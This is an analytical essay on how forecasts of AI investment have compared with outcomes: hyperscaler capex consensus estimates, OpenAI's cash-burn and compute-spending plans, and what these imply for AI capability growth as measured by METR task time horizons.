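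Revisions provide a second check, which can be made before the outcome is known. A forecast that uses all available information should change only in response to news, so the direction of its revisions should be unpredictable. If an outsider can reliably predict that today's forecast will be higher in six months, the forecast is missing something that people already know.

Forecasts made at different times have to cover the same companies to be comparable. Forecasts of 2027 capex published in late 2026 range from about $1 trillion to $1.6 trillion, and much of that gap comes from which companies they count. The table's sources are 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) for the investment bank Jefferies, 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) for Goldman Sachs, Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* for the research firm TrendForce, and Insider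 Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) for Morgan Stanley.

| Forecast of 2027 capex | Companies covered | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consensus, cited by Jefferies in November | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | $1.04 trillion |
| Consensus, cited by Goldman Sachs in September | Five US hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs strategists, September | The same five | $1.2 trillion |
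| TrendForce, October | Nine, four of them Chinese | Over $1.5 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, November | Eight | About $1.6 trillion |

A reader who took the second figure as September's forecast and the fourth as October's would see a jump of more than a third in a month, mostly because the fourth figure covers more companies.

Even a consistent hyperscaler total is only a rough measure of AI investment. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) estimates that the 2026 total is about $200 billion less than global AI investment, because it omits private companies and most foreign ones. The total is also about $200 billion more than US AI investment, because hyperscalers build abroad and spend on things other than AI.

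### Analysts' forecasts for 2024 to 2027

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus estimate implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20%, but actual growth was more than 50% in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). The realisation ratio (actual spending divided by forecast spending) was therefore at least 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25, each time. More exact figures attributed to the bank give ratios of 1.29 for 2024 (19% growth expected, 54% actual) and 1.34 for 2025 (22% expected, 64% actual).

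The error for 2026 looks larger. In December 2025 the consensus for the year was $527 billion, and by August 2026 it had reached $794 billion. If companies spend that much, the ratio of actual to forecast spending will be about 1.5. An earlier estimate, from the start of the October 2025 earnings season, was $465 billion for the whole year. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta alone spent $493 billion in the first nine months, according to CFi.CN's *北美云厂资本开支翻倍 AI算力链迎全球共振* (2026).

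Analysts also wrongly predicted that spending growth would slow. In December 2025 they expected it to fall from 75% in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was at least 84% for the four largest companies.

Forecasts for 2027 have risen even more. Between January and September 2026, analysts raised their combined estimate for 2026 and 2027 by about 66%, or $750 billion (张, *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*). That implies a January total of about $1.14 trillion. Subtracting $527 billion for 2026 leaves about $610 billion for 2027. The 2027 estimate rose to $920 billion by June (龙, 2026, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*) and $1.1 trillion by September.

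| Date of consensus | 2026, $ billion | 2027, $ billion | Implied growth in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 465 | | |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | 527 | About 610 | 16% |
| June 2026 | About 750 | 920 | 22% |
| August to September 2026 | 794 | 1,100 | 39% |

Companies will therefore spend more in 2026 than analysts expected in January for 2027.

The earliest forecasts were lower still. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) compared analysts' first estimates of fiscal 2027 spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle with those of August 2026. The estimates had risen by an average of 183%. Alphabet's had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, and Microsoft's had the smallest increase, at 78%.

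### Level spending after 2027

The consensus forecast almost stops growing just after the period for which companies give guidance. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending at about $1.1 trillion in both 2027 and 2029, and slightly higher, at about $1.2 trillion, in both 2028 and 2030. Growth would fall from about 40% in 2027 to an average of around 3% a year over the next three years. The IEA's solar scenarios had the same shape, with each edition starting from a higher level than the last and then staying near it.

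The flat forecast after 2027 looks more like a lack of information about later years than a prediction about them. Analysts could have good reasons to expect a slowdown, since capex already takes nearly all of the hyperscalers' operating cash flow, but a company that expected to run short of money would probably cut spending after 2027 rather than hold it level for three years. Fewer analysts may also publish estimates for 2030 than for 2027, and those who do may update them less often.

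A widely cited estimate of spending on the whole AI build-out is higher, but it also shows growth slowing. *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs analysis (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), puts total AI capex at $7.6 trillion from 2026 to 2031, with annual spending rising from $765 billion to $1.6 trillion. Constant growth between those endpoints would give a total of only about $6.9 trillion, so the estimate implies that spending rises quickly at first and more slowly later. If spending reached $1.1 trillion in 2027, for example, it would then grow by an average of about 10% a year to 2031.

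This estimate starts from analysts' forecasts of Nvidia's data center revenue, so it does not independently confirm their view. Lee and Greenbaum assume that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing hardware, and work out the buildings and power that the hardware needs. Each processor in their model costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overhead. At $15 million per megawatt for a data center and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power, housing and powering each processor costs up to another $63,000. If analysts' forecasts for Nvidia are 30% too low, the estimate will be too low by about the same proportion. Lee and Greenbaum present the estimate as a way to test such assumptions rather than as a forecast.

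Another Goldman Sachs estimate, based on guidance from chip suppliers, doesn't flatten in 2028. 张 reports the estimate as about $1.3 trillion of AI infrastructure spending in 2027 and $2.0 trillion in 2028, although the 42% growth rate given for 2028 implies closer to $1.85 trillion. These figures include buyers other than the hyperscalers, but that difference alone should put them above the consensus by a similar proportion in both years. They are about 18% higher in 2027 and at least 50% higher in 2028.

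Suppliers can also be too optimistic, because their customers may delay or cancel orders. Still, a chipmaker planning production for 2028 has discussed that year with its customers, while an analyst relying on public guidance may have no figures beyond 2026.

### OpenAI's forecasts of its own cash burn

Companies know more about their plans than analysts do, but they also revise those plans. OpenAI has repeatedly changed its forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the money coming in. The first three forecasts below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last comes from Dina (2026), *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Negative numbers indicate cash burn.

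| Cash flow, $ billion | Early 2025 forecast | Autumn 2025 forecast | Early 2026 forecast | December 2026 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 | |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 | −45 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 | −40 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 | |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 | |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 | |

In a year, OpenAI's forecast five-year cash flow went from a $14 billion surplus to a $179 billion deficit. The deficit then reached about $305 billion in May 2026 and narrowed to $278 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The last two figures may be based on slightly different measures of cash flow.

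OpenAI's forecast for 2030 barely changed, while its forecasts for the years before 2030 got much worse. It delayed the year it expected to stop burning cash from 2029 to 2030, but still expected to make about $40 billion in 2030. This is like the repeated forecast for the firm that starts ten projects a year, where the expected change keeps moving into the future.

However, the errors are not all in the same direction. OpenAI burned slightly less cash in 2025 than it had forecast that autumn, and its latest forecast of cash burn for 2027 is $17 billion lower than its forecast from early 2026.

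Cash burn is also a poor measure of investment, because it falls when revenue rises. Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough estimate of total spending. In early 2026 OpenAI expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and $62 billion in 2027. By December it expected $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027.

| OpenAI's implied spending | Early 2026 forecast | December 2026 forecast | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
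| 2026 | $55 billion | $80 billion | +45% |
| 2027 | $119 billion | $145 billion | +22% |

OpenAI therefore raised its implied spending for both years, even though its expected cash burn for 2027 fell. The calculation is approximate because customers do not always pay in the year a company records the revenue.

### Its plans for compute

Reported forecasts of OpenAI's compute spending through 2030 have kept rising. In September 2025, OpenAI planned to rent $350 billion of servers from cloud providers and another $100 billion as backup, according to *OpenAI to spend $100 billion over five years on backup servers* (Kachwala and Bajwa, 2025). *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 it would spend about $600 billion. By July the figure was $750 billion, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly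 rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026), while a presentation from the same month put compute and infrastructure together at $856 billion.

| Date | Narrower figure | Broader figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | $350 billion, without backup servers | $450 billion, with backup servers |
| February 2026 | About $600 billion, compute | $665 billion, training and running AI models |
| July 2026 | $750 billion, compute | $856 billion, compute and infrastructure |

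Stan warns that the $600 billion and $856 billion figures may cover different things, so some of the 43% increase may come from a difference in definition. With definitions matched as closely as possible, the narrower figure still rose by 25% between February and July, and the broader one by 29%.

Some reported figures are too different to belong in the series. In the same month as the $450 billion plan, *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) put computing costs for 2025 to 2030 at just over $150 billion. OpenAI can't have tripled its plans in two weeks, so this figure probably covers only some of its compute. Including it would make the later increases look much larger than they were.

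The best-known figure is the $1.4 trillion that OpenAI said it had committed to spend on infrastructure "in the coming years". The $600 billion plan is less than half that, but it isn't necessarily a cut, because it ends in 2030 and the $1.4 trillion has no stated end date. OpenAI's $138 billion agreement with Amazon runs for eight years, and its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft has no published schedule, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*.

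Suppose OpenAI signs a ten-year contract for $100 billion of compute, starting in 2028, with equal payments each year. It would be accurate to report either the full $100 billion commitment or the $30 billion due by the end of 2030.

Partners such as Oracle finance the construction of much of the data center capacity OpenAI uses, so an infrastructure total may include a data center's full cost years before OpenAI has paid that much in rent. This financing also explains how OpenAI's planned compute spending could rise while its expected cash burn fell.

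Some of the difference between $1.4 trillion and $600 billion may still be a real reduction, since OpenAI presented the lower figure as a more moderate target. A forecast that put all $1.4 trillion into the years before 2030 would probably be far too high, but one based on the $450 billion plan from September 2025 would already be well below OpenAI's latest estimate.

### Why analysts' forecasts were too low

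Analysts seem to rely heavily on what companies tell them. Their estimates of 2026 spending rose from $465 billion to $527 billion after companies reported their third-quarter results in 2025, and rose again after later reports. In August 2026, 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised its 2026 guidance from $200 billion to $220 billion, and Alphabet from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. An analyst who repeats company guidance will be too low each time a company raises it. Relying on guidance would also explain why the consensus goes flat after 2027, when there is little guidance to follow.

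Some of the increases reflected information that forecasters did not have at the time. The Decoder reported that OpenAI bought more expensive computing capacity at short notice in 2025 because demand for its products exceeded its expectations. Analysts covering its suppliers could hardly have foreseen that demand if OpenAI did not. Alphabet's shares fell 7% the day after it raised its spending plans in July 2026, which suggests that investors had not expected that increase either.

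However, Goldman Sachs predicted several of the revisions from public information. In December 2025, when the consensus for 2026 was $527 billion, it argued that spending could be up to $200 billion higher, based on spending in earlier technology booms as a share of the economy. By August 2026, the consensus had risen by more than that. In June 2026, the bank's base case for 2027 was $1.1 trillion, against a consensus of $920 billion, and by September the consensus had reached $1.1 trillion. If analysts had been responding only to unpredictable news, Goldman should not have been able to predict the revisions so easily. But two or three correct predictions are a small sample, and predictions of more growth during a boom are often right.

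Caution may also have kept forecasts low. Investors were already worried in 2024 that technology companies were spending too much on AI, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Strategists Say Big Tech’s AI Splurge Worries Investors* (2024). An analyst who took that worry seriously could have published a low forecast without being biased. Suppose that each year there is an 80% chance that the boom continues and spending grows by 60%, and a 20% chance that it ends and spending falls by 40%. Average growth is then 40%. A forecast of 40% would be too low in four years out of five, and would have about a 50% chance of being too low three years in a row.

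The forecasts were probably too low for this to be the whole explanation. If a continuing boom meant growth of about 55%, analysts forecasting 20% would have had to believe at the start of each year that there was a 37% chance of a 40% fall. Few analysts seem to have thought a collapse was that likely.

### Higher prices

Higher prices can also push spending above forecasts even if companies buy no extra compute. TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 capex growth from 50% to 60% partly for this reason. According to 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), TrendForce expected complete systems to cost more and component shortages to push up suppliers' quotes. Some suppliers were also demanding prepayments to guarantee delivery, so cloud companies would have to pay earlier.

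TrendForce's figure for 2026 spending is $957 billion, so raising growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% adds about $96 billion to that year's spending. If higher prices caused the entire increase, companies would spend 6.7% more for the same equipment. If prepayments caused it, companies would receive the equipment they had prepaid for in 2028 and have less left to pay that year. In both cases, a forecaster who converted the extra $96 billion into compute for 2027 would overestimate that year's compute.

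The vintage test should therefore separate price from quantity:

Quantity ratio = spending ratio ÷ (actual price ÷ expected price)

If analysts forecast $1 trillion, companies spend $1.3 trillion, and prices are 10% higher than expected, the ratio of actual to forecast is 1.3 for spending but only 1.18 for quantity, so higher prices account for more than a third of the error.

Higher prices are unlikely to explain most of the errors so far. Prices would have to be about 50% above what analysts expected to account for the whole shortfall in the 2026 forecast. Epoch AI estimates that newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold in 2025, so companies were clearly buying much more equipment. But price increases have become more important in 2026, so forecasts in dollars are now a worse guide to compute than they were a year ago.

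Analysts' reliance on company guidance is probably the best explanation for why their spending forecasts are flat after 2027. Their errors one year ahead seem to come from both that reliance and unexpectedly strong demand. Data on when analysts raise their 2028 estimates would help separate the two causes. If they do so mainly when companies first give guidance for that year, they were waiting for guidance, but if they do so earlier, as AI revenue grows, they were responding to demand.

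### What three boom years can prove

If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of their being too low in all three years from 2024 to 2026 would be one in eight, so that pattern suggests bias but is far from conclusive. Splitting the total among five companies doesn't give 15 independent results, because the companies compete for the same customers and respond to the same news. Counting each updated forecast separately doesn't help much either, because one surprise can make ten successive forecasts of 2026 too low.

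Barron's reports that over the past decade, analysts raised their first estimates of these companies' capex by an average of 33%, so the tendency to start too low is probably older than the current boom. But Barron's chose companies that are now the largest spenders. That group is less likely to include companies whose plans shrank, so 33% probably overstates how much analysts underestimate capex in general.

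A forecaster could correct the 2027 consensus of $1.1 trillion by multiplying it by past realisation ratios of 1.29 to 1.5, which gives $1.4–1.65 trillion. This correction may be too large, because analysts have already become less cautious. They expected growth of about 20% at the start of 2024 and 2025 but now expect 39% for 2027, close to the average for the past six years. Applying about half of the past correction gives roughly $1.3 trillion, slightly above Goldman's $1.2 trillion. Using half is a judgment, because three data points are too few to determine the right fraction.

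None of those three years included a downturn, and ratios measured during a boom can be unreliable in a downturn, as they were when Australia's mining boom ended. The forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of a fall in spending separately, as well as shifting the central estimate upward.

Opinions differ on how likely a fall is. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks AI spending may peak in 2026 or at least pause. The bank notes that investors have begun to demand noticeably higher returns for lending to companies and insuring their debt. But in August, Goldman found that all its leading indicators of AI capex, including chip rental prices and imports of chipmaking equipment, were near their highest levels since 2022. The two sets of evidence may be compatible, since orders can stay strong for some time after lenders become nervous.

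The flat consensus for 2028 to 2030 deserves more doubt than the figure for 2027. If Alphabet spends what analysts now expect in 2027, their first estimates of its capex for that year were too low by a factor of almost four, a much larger error than any made one year ahead. A forecaster can check the later years by saving today's estimates before analysts replace them. If the 2028 figure rises over the next year and the estimates for 2029 and 2030 rise only enough to stay level with it, that would be good evidence of stasis bias. If companies instead cut spending in 2028, even the flat path will have been too high.

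## Carrying an investment forecast through to AI capability

A forecaster who accepts the flat consensus for capex in 2028 to 2030 is in effect also forecasting slower AI progress. How much slower depends on how closely capability follows compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) proposes a model in which the two grow in proportion. The paper applies this model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plan and finds that some milestones would arrive years late. Progress since then has been much faster than the paper projected, probably in part because AI now does some of the research.

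### From compute to task length

The measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's task time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its software tasks, then fits a curve of the AI's success rate against the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had by then been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

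Whitfill and colleagues start from two relationships:

Time horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Yearly change in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*C* is the compute used for training, and *A* measures how much the algorithms get out of it. *E* is the compute used for experiments, which is how algorithms improve. Dividing the second line by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. That rate can hold steady only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research and development (R&D) compute, then:

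Growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which 1% more training compute lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Together these imply that the horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when its compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate.

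A seven-month doubling time means the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. Suppose R&D compute has been growing at that rate too. If compute growth halved, the horizon would double every 14 months. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving the rate means compute grows by the square root of 3.3, or 1.8-fold, a year. Each dollar buys about 40% more compute every year, so spending growth of 30% a year would produce that compute growth. With flat spending, the horizon would take about 25 months to double.

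In this model, the relevant investment is an AI company's spending on research compute, including compute it rents. That spending could keep growing even if hyperscaler capex stayed flat.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The equation requires γ to be constant, so that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies the horizon by the same amount. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so comparing models within a family separates the effect of compute from that of better methods.

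With the horizon and training compute both on logarithmic scales, one slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama sizes on the same amount of text, which wastes compute on the biggest one. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

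The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is limited evidence for the whole model because it tests only γ, not how experiments improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the result decisive. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally does.

The leveling off at the top affects the forecast. Letting γ decline as compute grows improved the fit slightly and lengthened the delay to one-week tasks from two years to seven.

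Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another reason to doubt a constant γ. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in horizons may therefore have required unusually little compute.

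### How much the forecast depends on OpenAI's plan

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate and that compute growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute would then stay close to its trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly afterward. AI would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend implies. It would complete them with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies.

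The delays grow because a slowdown affects only the doublings that come after it:

Delay = doublings still needed when growth slows × (new doubling time − old doubling time)

The published delays give a rough idea of the new doubling time. A working month is about four working weeks, so moving from one-week to one-month tasks takes two doublings, and this move adds two years to the delay. Each doubling therefore takes about a year longer, or 19 months instead of seven. That corresponds to compute growing about 1.55-fold a year. If compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, spending is growing by only about 10% a year.

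The table applies the formula to other rates of spending growth after the slowdown. The middle column approximately reproduces the published forecast.

| Milestone | Spending grows 30% a year | Spending grows 10% a year | Spending stays flat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 1.2 years late | 2 years late | 3 years late |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 2.3 years late | 4 years late | 6 years late |
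| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 4 years late | 7 years late | 10.5 years late |

OpenAI had little reason in 2025 to plan for 2030 in detail, and no plan covers the years after that. Yet the growth rate for those years accounts for most of the longest delays. The forecast uses one company's early plan much as other forecasters use a list of known projects, and it can have the same stasis bias.

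OpenAI's planned compute spending through 2030 has since roughly doubled. If this means twice as much R&D compute in 2030, the horizon would be about twice as long by then, and one fewer slow doubling would be needed afterwards. Both delays would shrink by 19 months, from four years to about two and a half and from seven years to about five and a half.

The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the extra money will go to higher prices and some to serving customers, which the model leaves out. The effect also depends on when the money is spent. Extra spending in 2027 and none in 2030 would raise the total without raising the growth rate that the forecast carries forward. Whitfill and colleagues published a web tool that converts any yearly path of spending or compute into a path for the horizon, but using it with OpenAI's newer totals would require dividing them into years first.

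OpenAI is also only one company. If its compute growth slows while Anthropic's or Google's does not, the best available AI may not be delayed at all.

### Whether AI research can make up for less compute

The main objection to this forecast is that AI could improve AI without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption in their main model, where only experimental compute improves algorithms, so having ten times as many researchers, human or AI, would not speed up algorithmic progress.

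An appendix relaxes this assumption by adding human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, the same equation implies that effective research labor would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to avoid any slowdown. No company could hire that fast, but AI agents might supply the labor.

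The AI Futures Project's model measures progress in effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. Growth in effective compute depends on trends in compute and human labor, and on how far AI has automated the research. In the model, a company must also train a new AI before the company can benefit from better algorithms (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). This limits how fast progress can become when compute is scarce.

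A compute slowdown matters much less in AI Futures Project's model. Early in 2026, the group projected that if progress continued at 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When it allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, that period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, a delay of up to a year. These dates are sooner than most of those in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, so a slowdown has less time to affect them, and automation offsets some of its effect.

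The model's compute forecast can go out of date. Lifland and colleagues report that Halstead noted in August that its inputs dated from the previous December and that he had since come to expect more AI capex.

The best evidence on automation so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Readers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

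The estimate surprised even forecasters who expected rapid automation. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that it implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. They now all expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

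Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the finding refutes the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If compute strictly limited progress, extra AI labor would have achieved little, yet progress roughly doubled without an acceleration in compute growth. The argument would be weaker if Anthropic's own compute grew unusually fast that year, which is possible because it has been buying so much capacity. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, for example if the best new algorithms work only in larger training runs. Whitfill and colleagues' assumption therefore looks too strict for 2026, but it could fit 2030 better if AI labor becomes plentiful and experiments remain expensive.

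### How capability forecasts have fared

Forecasts of AI capability for 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI graded a survey in which 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress, predicted results for the end of that year.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
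| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Respondents' forecasts were furthest off on revenue, which helps pay for compute. They often extrapolated growth of two- to threefold a year, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold from the end of 2024. People can evidently forecast next year's AI capabilities well and still misjudge the money behind them, and that money matters more at longer horizons.

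Forecasts for 2026 have been too low. In January, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within two months one model had reached about 12 hours, and she concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's level, it would have reached 40 hours only around the start of 2028,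 and Whitfill and colleagues' slowdown would have delayed that by another two years.

Compute growth alone can't easily explain the difference. A 3.6-month doubling time means about tenfold growth a year, so in the proportional model R&D compute would also have to grow about tenfold a year, but the world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025. AI labor and reinforcement learning may each explain some of the gap. Reinforcement learning is a training method that rewards successful answers, and it has worked especially well for coding.

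AI's time horizon is now two doublings short of one-month tasks. At the latest growth rate, AI would complete half of these tasks by mid-2027. Even if the horizon's growth rate halved immediately, AI would reach that point in early 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's 2025 plan has much effect. On METR's measure, the 2033 forecast is almost certainly too late.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. METR warned in May that its old set of tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new set includes longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that different ways of handling the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings,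 which would take about four months at the current pace and nearly two years at the 19-month doubling time.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, also shows faster progress. Epoch AI's November newsletter gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equals about four months of progress at that rate. Scores should be compared within one edition of the index, because Lee's earlier *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported 166 for Astra rather than 169. The AI Futures Model assumes that the index rises in a straight line when effective compute grows at a steady rate. A lasting rise above that line would suggest that effective compute is growing at an increasing rate, but one record is not enough to establish this.

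Benchmarks also overstate how well AI does ordinary work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

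Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the horizons he estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because he extrapolated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch index rather than using METR measurements. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October.

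A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons in real work doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would close in a year and a half. At the 19-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's 2025 plan, it would close in eight years.
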